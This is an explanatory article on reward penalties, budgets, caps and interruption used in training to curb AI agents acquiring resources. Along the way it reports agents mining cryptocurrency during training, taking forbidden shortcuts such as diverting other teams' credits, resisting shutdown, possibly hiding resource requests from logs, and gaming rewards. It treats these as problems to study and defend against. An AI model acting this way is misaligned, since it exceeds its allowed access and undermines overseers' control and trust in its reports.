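# Penalties, budgets and interruption in training as checks on acquisitive AI agents

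## How training can reward acquisition, and where a penalty acts

An AI agent is a model that uses tools over several steps to finish a task. It may read files, run programs, search the web or ask for access to another system. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to do whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Acquisition means picking up compute, money, access, data or permissions beyond what the task needs. When the score depends only on the result, an agent can do this and still earn full marks. A related behavior, persistence, means acting to keep running or to avoid a shutdown.

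Researchers have proposed five main ways to keep training from rewarding acquisition: charging for resources, penalizing side effects, limiting permissions, interrupting the agent at random, and rewarding it for stopping cleanly. Each acts at some point in the training loop, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted accordingly.

### Attempt, score, update

An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to the final reward. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes the loop for an agent that answers questions with outside tools. At each turn, the model writes a thought and picks either a tool call or a finish action. The result of a tool call is added to the text the model reads next, while a finish action submits an answer and ends the episode. The agent's policy is a learned rule that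 assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far in the episode. Outcome reward is a number that depends only on the result, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training changes the policy to raise the average reward across the training tasks.

In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an "advantage". *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. The update makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Under plain outcome reward, every token (word or word-fragment) in an attempt gets the same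 advantage, whether or not it was part of a step that helped produce the result. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) describes this signal as stable but coarse.

### The second machine

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program so that its tests pass within a time limit, and it can request a second machine. One machine is enough if the agent runs only the tests relevant to its repair. With two, it can run every test and still finish in time. In a group of eight attempts, the agent requests the second machine in four, and three of those pass. Of the four attempts with one machine, two pass.

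With a reward of 1 for passing, the group average is 0.625. A passing attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and a failing one −0.625. Now take 0.3 off the reward of every attempt that used the second machine. The group average drops to 0.475 and the sums change sign:

| Attempts | Advantages added up, outcome reward only | Advantages added up, with a charge of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four with the second machine (three pass) | 3 × 0.375 − 0.625 = **+0.5** | 3 × 0.225 − 0.775 = **−0.1** |
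| Four with one machine (two pass) | 2 × 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = **−0.5** | 2 × 0.525 − 2 × 0.475 = **+0.1** |

Without the penalty, the update makes the agent more likely to request a machine, even though the task never required one. The penalty makes the request less likely because it is larger than 0.25, the difference between the two pass rates (75% and 50%). With a penalty below 0.25, the request would still become more likely, but more slowly.

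If using the second machine made no difference to the pass rate, the pushes for and against it would cancel out on average, and only chance would strengthen or weaken the habit. Outcome reward therefore reinforces acquisition that helps a little, but it does not systematically reinforce or remove useless acquisition. For example, when all eight attempts in a group pass, every advantage is zero, and an agent that has already picked up the habit keeps it. A penalty of 0.3 for using the second machine restores a difference. If four of the eight attempts used it, each of those gets an advantage of −0.15 and each of the others gets +0.15.

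But if all eight attempts took the machine, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, and the advantages are zero again. A penalty can only work if at least some attempts don't take the resource.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, using a toy world. They trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet. When the models' earlier training data showed that switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When the data showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which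 at least one attempt would switch and win. Runs had even odds of learning the switch when that number was about 35. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned on the ordinary budget.

The figure of 35 changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so it should not be applied to a large coding agent, but the reasoning behind it still holds. An agent that rarely tries to acquire something gets few chances to learn that acquisition is rewarded, and one that nearly always takes the second machine may never learn that it could have managed with one, whatever the penalty.

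### Surplus tool calls in real training

Something like the second machine appears when real agents are trained, usually as surplus tool calls. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. It reports that agents trained almost entirely on outcome reward tend to call their tools too often, and that code earns credit merely for accompanying a right answer. *ASTRA* (2026), a project on training agents for multi-turn tool use, compared different rewards. Turns and tool calls rose sharply when training rewarded only the share of sub-tasks solved, and calls fell sharply when it rewarded only the number of sub-tasks solved per call. Training stayed stable with a combination of the two, 2pr/(p + r), where r is the share of sub-tasks solved and p the number solved per call. Under this formula, an agent that solves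 all four of its sub-tasks scores 1 if it makes four calls and about 0.67 if it makes eight.

Feng and colleagues address surplus calls without a penalty. Their method checks what answer the model would give just before a tool call and again after it. If the answer was already right before the call, the call gets no credit for the final result. This works well for a call that changes nothing. It would not work for the second machine, which did turn some failures into passes, because the method measures whether a call helped, while acquisition depends on whether the task could have been done without it.

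### Why extra resources would help at all

The example stipulated that the second machine raised the pass rate, but the argument that extra resources help with most goals is older than language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other tendencies, "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's later post *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Its goal is harmless, but gives it reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to run its algorithms, and money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors.

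Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the "instrumental convergence thesis": some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Continuing to run is one such aim, since an agent that is still running later can do more for its goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources without limit to check and recheck the count, as long as doing so had no relevant downside. A penalty in training is an attempt to create such a downside.

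Researchers dispute whether an agent will pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare also matter. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving the agent's desires, but no better than even odds that the agent would choose to promote its own survival or acquire resources.

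These objections target predictions of catastrophe, and they weigh less against the training argument. Training can reinforce acquisition whether or not the agent wants anything, as long as attempts with the extra resource score better, and outcome reward counts nothing against them. Conduct learned in earlier training can protect against this, because it may make the agent try to take things so rarely that there is little for training to reinforce.

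Measurements also leave open how often training produces acquisitive behavior. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models current in spring 2026 seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits out of another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), a count that includes shutdown resistance and some related shortcuts as well as resource-taking. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The behavior was rare but far from random. The study tested finished models, so it does not isolate what reinforcement learning contributed.

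In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model at 16 points in its training. The share of responses that expressed power-seeking or deceptive reasoning was 25.0% before preference tuning and 38.2% after it. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final model. On this evidence, rewarding checkable results does not steadily increase such reasoning. But the benchmark has only 76 items, and the two judge models agreed on just 55% of them at the peak. It also scores what the model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what an agent does when it can acquire a resource.

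### Where each design acts

Permission limits act earliest, before the episode starts. The training team decides which tools, accounts and machines the agent can reach. It could give the coding agent no way to request a second machine, or no way to mine cryptocurrency, which the agent ROME actually did during training. Random interruption acts while the agent is working. The training system stops some episodes at unpredictable moments, so the agent cannot plan around the stops.

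The remaining designs change the score. A charge lowers the score for each unit of a resource the agent used. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), on reinforcement learning for multi-step tool use, includes such a charge, with a free allowance: if the reference solution takes four tool calls, the agent can make six before further calls lower its score. A side-effect penalty compares the agent's surroundings with a baseline, such as their state before the agent began, and lowers the score for changes the task did not call for, such as a second machine left running. A reward for clean stopping raises the score when an agent ordered to halt does so promptly, leaves its work in a safe state and does not resist.

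Where a check acts in training affects what the agent can learn. A penalty works by making attempts that took the resource score differently from attempts that did not. A permission limit removes the first kind of attempt. If no attempt ever gets a second machine, none shows what having one is worth, and training may not change whatever inclination the policy had to take one. But what a model learns in one situation sometimes spreads to others. In one of the puzzle runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned on the other obstacles that switching after failure is rewarded. Restraint learned on one resource might spread to others in the same way, and so might a habit of taking.

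### What a fall in acquisition can mean

Suppose the team introduces the charge, and requests for a second machine drop from half of all attempts to almost none. The agent may have learned restraint, leaving the machine alone even though it is available and useful. It may have lacked the opportunity, perhaps because the team tightened permissions at the same time and requests no longer went through. Or it may now be acquiring resources in ways the team doesn't record. It might run its tests on a shared server whose use nobody counts, or still take a second machine but keep the request out of the logs. Only hiding the request is concealment, since the agent can use an uncounted server without trying to escape notice.

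The training score does not distinguish the rule "leave what the task does not need" from "leave what adds less to the score than its penalty takes away", and it can favor the second, which is the wrong one. In the example, an agent that uses one machine scores 0.5 on average. An agent that takes the second machine and incurs the penalty scores 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. An agent that gets the same help from a server the penalty does not count scores 0.75. If the policy finds that server during training, the update will reinforce using it more strongly than it reinforces restraint. Even without such a server, the two rules produce the same behavior as long as the penalty applies.

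Separating the three explanations therefore requires tests outside the training score. A tester can switch off the charge while the machine stays available, restore the permissions, count resources acquired by a route that the training meter ignored, or compare the agent's behavior when it does and does not appear to be watched. The resource has to be worth taking, as the results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues illustrate. When the rules permitted a shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about half a percent if it did not, although they had not become more restrained. The tests also have to include tasks that the agent cannot finish honestly. When the shortcut was forbidden, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs with the official route open and in 37 of 210 with that route blocked.

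## Charging for tokens, compute and tool calls

The charge of 0.3 in the second-machine example applied to a single yes-or-no choice. Real agents use resources continually as they write thousands of tokens, call search engines and code interpreters, and occupy machines. Researchers who have tested charges for this resource use mostly wanted models that were cheaper to run and were not studying acquisition. Their reward formulas would work equally well for machine-hours or access requests, and could go wrong in the same ways.

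### From a meter to a score

A training team decides what to count, such as tokens, searches or minutes on a machine. The software that runs the episode should do the counting, because training could otherwise reward an agent for underreporting its own use. The team then sets a penalty per unit and a formula that combines the total penalty with the outcome reward. After each attempt the software computes the combined reward, and training continues as usual.

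A single penalty can cover several resources. At made-up rates of 0.00005 per token, 0.02 per search and 0.2 per machine-hour, an attempt that wrote 2,000 tokens, searched three times and ran a second machine for half an hour would incur a penalty of 0.26. The methods below penalize tokens or tool calls, but none penalizes machine time.

In the formulas, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the length of the answer in tokens, including any reasoning written before it.

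### A flat price per token

The simplest rule subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

R = c − λℓ

With a penalty λ of 0.001 per token, a correct answer of 1,200 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while giving up after 50 tokens scores −0.05. Using more tokens raises the expected score only if the chance of a correct answer rises by more than the added penalty. If 600 more tokens would give the agent a 40% chance of solving a problem it would otherwise fail, using them changes the expected score by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The agent therefore has the most reason to give up on hard problems.

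In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with a fixed penalty on answer length. For about 100 steps, its answers got shorter and accuracy slipped only slightly. Then length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Early in training, few attempts would have given up, and the model's correct answers were about half as long as its wrong ones, so the penalty and the reward for correctness favored much the same attempts. This probably delayed the drop.

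### Charging only correct answers

One remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers, so that a quick wrong answer scores no better than a slow one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version, in which a correct answer of ℓ tokens scores 1 − γℓ and a wrong one scores 0. But with γ at 0.001, the 1,200-token correct answer still scores −0.2, which is now worse than any wrong answer. γ has to be low enough that even the longest correct answer scores above zero.

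Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a multiplier with a built-in floor:

R = c × (1 − α·σ(z))

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average of the other correct answers to the same question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and α, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average scores 0.89, one of average length 0.80, and one a standard deviation longer 0.71. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one at least 0.6, so the model never gains by giving up. Because z compares only answers to the same question, a typical 9,000-token answer to a hard problem gets no larger a penalty than a typical 300-token answer to an easy one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026)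 tested the same rule with α as high as 1.0, where a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average would score 0.27.

Arora and Zanette trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,200 math problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. The charge shortened answers most on easy problems. With α = 0.2, answers to grade-school problems were 77% shorter than after the same training without a charge (α = 0), while answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition, were 22% shorter. Answers also got shorter at α = 0, so a comparison with the original model would overstate the charge's effect.

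Standard GRPO can cancel the choice of α because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer's reward is α/2 above the average and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer's advantage after division is √3, or about 1.7, whatever the value of α, so an α of 0.01 favors short answers as strongly as an α of 0.4. When Arora and Zanette tried GRPO with this division, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own method leaves the division out.

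### Waiting until the answers are right

A team can also ignore length until the agent answers reliably. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first train a model for accuracy alone. In a shorter second stage they add a reward for brevity, but only on questions where every answer in the group is correct:

R = c + λ(1 − ℓ/L) if all answers in the group are correct, and R = c otherwise

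If the maximum length L is 10,000 tokens, answers of 2,000 and 5,000 tokens get bonuses of 0.8λ and 0.5λ. A bonus for brevity works like a penalty for length here, since advantages depend only on differences within a group. The rule also makes use of groups in which every answer is correct, which would otherwise provide no training signal. If any answer is wrong, the whole group loses the bonus and the reward depends only on correctness.

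Song and Zheng divide by the standard deviation, so λ cancels out of the advantages in all-correct groups. Its size therefore makes no difference in those groups, as long as it isn't zero. This did not visibly reduce accuracy, which averaged 55.3% over five math benchmarks before the second stage of training their 7-billion-parameter model and 56.1% after it.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a "lazy" length penalty from Yuan and colleagues that applies only to correct answers and switches off if accuracy across the batch drops.

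### Cutoffs and stated targets

A hard cutoff puts a limit in place of a price:

R = c if ℓ ≤ L, and 0 otherwise

The software stops the answer at a limit of L tokens, and an unfinished answer gets no reward. Length below the limit doesn't affect the reward, so an answer that uses 3,999 of 4,000 tokens scores as well as one that uses 400. ThinkPrune, a method by Hou and colleagues, lowers the limit in stages, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) retested a ThinkPrune model on four math benchmarks. Its answers were 66% shorter than the original model's, and its accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 33.1% for the original.

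*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes such losses to the rest of the training procedure rather than to the crudeness of the cutoff. After changes to that procedure, including normalizing rewards across the batch, a plain cutoff shortened output by more than 70%, with better accuracy than earlier length-control methods.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, softens the cutoff with a penalty on overlong answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty of this type, which rises linearly from zero at the start of a buffer before the limit to its full size at the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, an answer of 7,000 tokens receives half the full penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* also reduces the penalty for correct answers to hard questions. If only a quarter of the attempts solve a question, a correct answer receives a quarter of the usual penalty, while wrong answers and answers that hit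 the limit receive all of it.

The limit can also go into the prompt, where the model can read it. L1, a model trained with a method called length controlled policy optimization (LCPO), learns from prompts that include the instruction "Think for N tokens", as the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) explains. One version of L1 learns to match the target and another to stay under it. Simple rewards for the two would be:

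R = c − α·|ℓ − N| to match the target, and R = c − α·max(0, ℓ − N) to stay under it

With N = 1,000 and α = 0.0005, a correct answer of 1,400 tokens scores 0.8 under both rules. A correct answer of 600 tokens scores 0.8 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The first rule therefore rewards the model for using tokens it does not need, which is the wrong thing to teach an acquisitive agent. In the retest by Li and colleagues, the version of L1 that treats the target as a ceiling used 82% fewer tokens than the original model, and its accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower.

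### Prices that adjust during training

A penalty that suits the start of training may be too high later, when there is little surplus left to cut. Su and Cardie therefore tried a second version of their flat penalty, which they adjusted according to accuracy. After each step, the penalty changes by η × (accuracy − 0.62), where 0.62 is roughly the model's accuracy before training, but it never goes below zero. With η = 0.001 and an accuracy of 0.70, a penalty of 0.00100 rises to 0.00108.

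In their experiment, the penalty rate reached zero after about 100 steps and stayed close to it. Answers settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, down from about 5,000, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. But the penalty rate has to adjust quickly enough. When η was a tenth as large, the rate stayed high for too long and the model collapsed, as it had under the fixed rate.

In *LEASH*, the price follows length instead. A correct answer starts at r = 1 and a wrong one at r = −1, and the charge applies only to the part of an answer that exceeds a target length T:

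R = r − λ·max(0, ℓ/T − 1), held between −1 and 1

If T is 4,000 tokens and λ is 0.1, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens is 50% over target and scores 0.95. λ then changes with the average length of all answers. If they average 6,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 per step, and would double in 40 steps. If they average less than 4,000, it falls. The lower bound on R has the side benefit that, in practice, the penalty affects only correct answers, because wrong answers already score the minimum of −1.

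On a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the adjusting token penalty shortened answers by 63% and raised accuracy from 33.1% to 33.9%. A constant penalty of 0.1 shortened them by 58% and lowered accuracy to 31.5%. On a stronger model of 4 billion parameters, the choice of target mattered more than how the penalty was set. A target of 12,000 tokens lowered accuracy by one percentage point, while a target of 8,000 lowered it by about 5.5 points with the adjusting penalty and 5.7 with a constant one. Adjusting the penalty can keep token use at a target, but the team still has to choose a good target.

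### Charging for tool calls

An agent can usually drop a few hundred tokens of reasoning without harm, but it makes only a few tool calls, and skipping one search can leave it without the answer. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by penalizing tool calls only when the answer is correct. Its method, OTC-PO, multiplies the correctness reward, c, by a factor t that depends on the number of calls, m.

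For PPO, a training method that does not compare several attempts at the same question, the factor is t = cos(mπ/(2m + k)), where m is the number of calls and k is the maximum allowed. With k = 4, correct answers with zero to four calls score 1, 0.87, 0.71, 0.59 and 0.50. For GRPO, the factor depends on n, the fewest calls with which the agent has so far answered that question correctly. If n is at least 1, t = sin(mπ/(m + n)). Three calls score 0.71 on a question that the agent has solved with one call, but 1 on a question where three is its fewest so far. If the agent has solved the question without any calls (n = 0), the PPO formula applies.

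Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with two existing training setups that rewarded only correct answers. One let the agent search for facts, and the other let it run code to solve math problems.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object that a charge on every call can discourage calls the agent needs. Their method, EAPO, charges mainly on easy questions. It multiplies the reward by

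d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(m − n))

where d is the share of attempts at the question that failed, and n is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group. Take β = 0.5 and an attempt with two calls more than the minimum. If 14 of 16 attempts solved the question, the factor is 0.45. If only 2 of 16 did, it is 0.92.

EAPO also runs at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question without tools, so that there is something to compare the other attempts with. The prompt forbids tools, and the software blocks any call the model tries to make. This addresses the problem of the group in which all eight attempts took the second machine and the penalty canceled out. Chen and colleagues found that standard methods produce very few attempts without tools.

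| Method, model size and test | Accuracy without the charge | Accuracy with it | Calls per question without the charge | Calls with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC-PO (PPO), 7 billion, factual questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| OTC-PO (PPO), 3 billion, factual questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| OTC-PO (GRPO), 7 billion, AIME 2024 with code | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| EAPO, 7 billion, four sets of factual questions | 46.8% (F1 score) | 51.6% (F1 score) | 2.87 | 2.08 |
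| EAPO, 7 billion, five sets of math problems | 60.2% | 63.5% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

OTC-PO's headline result, a 68% cut in tool calls at almost the same accuracy, comes from the top row. Part of that cut may come from the prompt, since Wang and colleagues also told the search agents to call tools only when necessary. They did not change the prompt for the coding agents, whose calls still fell by two-thirds on AIME 2024, so the charge evidently has a large effect by itself. However, that exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

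EAPO reduced calls by 18% to 25% on average across three models, and accuracy rose. The method also changes how strongly training reinforces individual tokens, so the charge may not have caused the gain in accuracy.

The savings came almost entirely from factual questions. On grade-school math, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of the problems without any tools. After training with EAPO, it solved 92.0% and still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 after training without the charge. The charge should have the most effect on easy questions like these. One possible reason it didn't is that the attempts without tools ran under a prompt that forbade them, so the model could learn to solve problems without tools under that prompt and still call them whenever they were allowed.

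### How charging goes wrong

Short wrong answers are the most visible failure, and they can appear even when the length penalty looks harmless. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters with the reward R = c − 0.3ℓ/L, where c scores correctness, ℓ is the answer's length and L was 8,192 tokens. The penalty is at most 0.3, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. After 400 steps, the same run had looked successful, with 86.8% accuracy and 41% fewer tokens.

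Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, so that the rewards differ only by length. For example, the rewards for two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens differ by less than 0.004, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a correct answer and a wrong one. This strongly pushes the model toward shorter wrong answers. In a group of two, the advantages stay at +1 and −1 however small the difference in length, which is enough to keep up the pressure, although the paper describes them as growing without limit as the lengths converge.

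Penalizing tokens only in correct answers removes this pressure but leaves a similar one in groups where every answer is correct. Lee and colleagues trained with such a penalty twice, from different random starting points. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, the other at 59.6% and 591 tokens. They got a better result by giving correct answers a bonus for brevity, whose weight grew by 2% per step while accuracy held and shrank by 5% when it dropped. The resulting model kept 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens than the original, compared with a 26% reduction from training on correctness alone. On the hardest problems, however, this model's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

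With tool calls, the equivalent failure is an agent that does not use a tool when it needs one. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the PPO version of OTC-PO averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 calls on each of Wang and colleagues' seven question sets, including those that require combining several facts. It was less accurate than the model trained without a charge on six sets and equally accurate on the last. It seems to have learned to search once, whatever the question. The 7-billion-parameter model adapted its number of calls, averaging between 1.04 and 1.94 depending on the set, and maintained its accuracy. The GRPO version cut too many calls on one set of multi-step questions, where the larger model's calls fell from 2.52 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 34.0% to 31.1%.

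A charge can also stop an agent from learning what works. Suppose that 1 of 16 attempts solves a hard question, after four searches, and that the other 15 fail without searching. Under a flat charge of 0.3 per search, the successful attempt scores −0.2 and the failures score 0, so the update makes the only working approach less likely. OTC-PO multiplies the reward for correctness by a reward for making few calls, and under it the success scores at least 0.5 while the failures still score 0. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead, the model learned to collect the reward for few calls without answering correctly.

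A weakness of the GRPO version is that the record n can fall but not rise. One lucky guess without a search sets it to zero, and every later correct answer to that question that used a search scores less than 1.

Length penalties can have effects that measures of accuracy and length miss. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models trained with length penalties took more shortcuts, though their written reasoning became more faithful.

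### Spending less and acquiring less

Models trained in these ways usually use less of the penalized resource, even on test questions, where nobody computes a reward. But the test questions resemble the training questions and come with the same tools, so the reduction could be a habit specific to that setting.

None of the experiments gave a model the chance to acquire a new resource. During training, Wang and colleagues allowed their search agents four calls and their coding agents three. The agents could leave calls unused, but they could not ask for more, open another account or start a second machine. An agent that has learned to search once instead of three times might still accept every permission it is offered.

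The formulas give little reason to expect a trained agent to refuse a resource that helps it. Suppose the PPO version of OTC-PO counted the second machine from the earlier example as one tool call. With both machines, the coding agent passes 75% of the time and each pass scores 0.87, so it averages 0.65. With one machine, it passes 50% of the time and averages 0.50. Training would therefore reinforce taking the second machine. Models in these experiments could give up most of their tokens and calls because those had added little to accuracy. To deter an agent from taking a useful resource, the charge must be larger than the benefit, as in the second-machine example, and a team can set such a charge only if it knows roughly how large the benefit is.

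## Choosing a price or a cap, and how people game budgets

A training team seldom knows how much a resource adds to an agent's score, so it is hard to set a penalty for that resource. Pollution regulators have the same difficulty because they rarely know how much a factory owner gains from emitting smoke. The standard answer in economics is to base the charge on the harm the smoke does, not on the owner's gain. Economists have also worked out when a fixed limit works better than a charge, and have studied how people behave under budgets and fines.

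### Charging for the harm

In the early twentieth century, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the harm it does to others. If a factory owner pays for the damage from each ton of smoke, emitting a ton makes sense only when it is worth more to the owner than the damage.

Suppose each use of the second machine costs the team $2 and a successful repair is worth $10. The charge is then 2/10, or 0.2. If the machine raises the pass rate from 50% to 75%, the team gains $2.50 on average for its $2, and training rightly still reinforces the request. The earlier charge of 0.3 would have prevented this worthwhile use. On tasks where the machine adds only ten percentage points, a charge of 0.2 makes requests less likely. The team doesn't have to work out in advance which tasks justify using the machine. But the agent still learns to take anything that raises its expected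 reward by more than the charge, even when it doesn't need it.

Pigou's rule works only if the team knows the harm. Tokens and machine-hours have a known price, but a credential (a password or key that opens another system) may do no harm in most episodes and enormous harm in one. Suppose one misuse does as much harm as 1,000 repairs do good. If misuse happens once in 1,000 uses, the right charge per use is 1, which cancels the reward for a success. If it happens once in 100,000 uses, the right charge is 0.01. A team that has never seen a misuse can't tell which figure is closer.

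The count also has to be complete, because an agent that gets the same help from an unmetered server avoids the charge without reducing the harm. The training method has to preserve the price too, and standard GRPO does not because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### When a cap works better than a price

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared charging for pollution with ordering producers to meet a fixed standard. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every price there is a quantity that gives the same result. Usually the regulator has to choose before knowing what compliance will cost. A fixed quantity then holds even where it turns out to be very expensive, while under a price the quantity itself varies. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

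Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The formula describes something the regulator wants more of, such as clean air. For an agent, the equivalent is leaving a resource alone. C″ measures how quickly the sacrifice per unit grows as the agent gives up more of the resource. B″, which is zero or negative, reflects how quickly the harm per unit grows as the agent uses more. If each unit does 4 points more harm than the one before, B″ is −4. The variance σ² measures how far the agent's need tends to differ from what the team expected.

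A price is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and a cap is better when C″ is smaller. The variance multiplies the difference between them without changing which is better, so widely varying needs strengthen the case for a price when harm rises slowly and for a cap when harm rises fast.

Suppose that x thousand extra tokens raise the chance of passing by 10x − x² percentage points on an easy task and by 14x − x² on a hard one. Half the tasks are of each kind, and the team can't tell them apart in advance. Each thousand tokens costs the team as much as 4 percentage points are worth. At a price of 4 points, the agent stops when another thousand tokens would add less than 4 points. The best single cap is 4,000 tokens, and the agent uses all of them on both kinds of task, because each token still raises the chance of passing and the agent isn't charged for them.

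Now suppose the same two formulas give the benefit of contacting x outside servers, and the total harm is 2x² points. Contacting two servers does 8 points of harm, and contacting four does 32. The best price is 8 points per server, and the best cap is two servers.

| Resource and control | Use on an easy task | Use on a hard task | Average benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, price of 4 points per thousand | 3,000 | 5,000 | 17 points |
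| Tokens, cap of 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16 points |
| Servers, price of 8 points each | 1 | 3 | 11 points |
| Servers, cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 points |

The formula gives the same differences. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, the price does better than the cap by 4 × 2/8 = 1 point for tokens, where B″ is 0, and worse by 1 point for servers, where B″ is −4.

A cap's advantage over a price is much larger when harm rises sharply at a threshold. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. The first credential that opens a customer database is a similar threshold, as is the first outside connection through which data can leak. For these, the best cap is often zero. The argument for a cap is even stronger if the agent gains most from a resource on the tasks where the resource is most dangerous, as with an administrator's password on critical systems. Under a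 price, the agent would use the resource most on those tasks.

Prices also work badly when a small error in the price causes a large change in use. The second machine is an extreme case, since the agent takes it if the charge is slightly below 0.25 but not if it is slightly above.

Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator can't correct a mistake for some time, but a training team can adjust a token price after every update. *LACONIC* (2026) does this to keep a model's average answer length near a chosen budget, and it worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Single episodes can still exceed the target, however. This hardly matters for tokens, but it matters for credentials because misusing one even once can do all the harm the team wanted to prevent.

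Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared the two approaches on agents. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code that operates simulated apps. Each episode had a budget of tokens, steps or tool calls, and the agent could see how much remained. One reward penalized use from the first unit. Under another, the agent could finish an attempt that went over budget but got no reward for it. A third setup cut the agent off at the limit.

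Lamb and colleagues scored each method by the share of tasks it solved within budget, and measured how far it fell short of the best method at each budget. The average shortfall was 3.8 percentage points for the price, 3.3 for the zero reward and 7.6 for the cutoff. Most comparisons rest on a single training run per method, so the small difference between the price and the zero reward is weak evidence that either is better. They suggest that the cutoff did worse because it removed everything past the limit from training. They add that keeping to a budget under a cutoff is no evidence that an agent has learned to stop.

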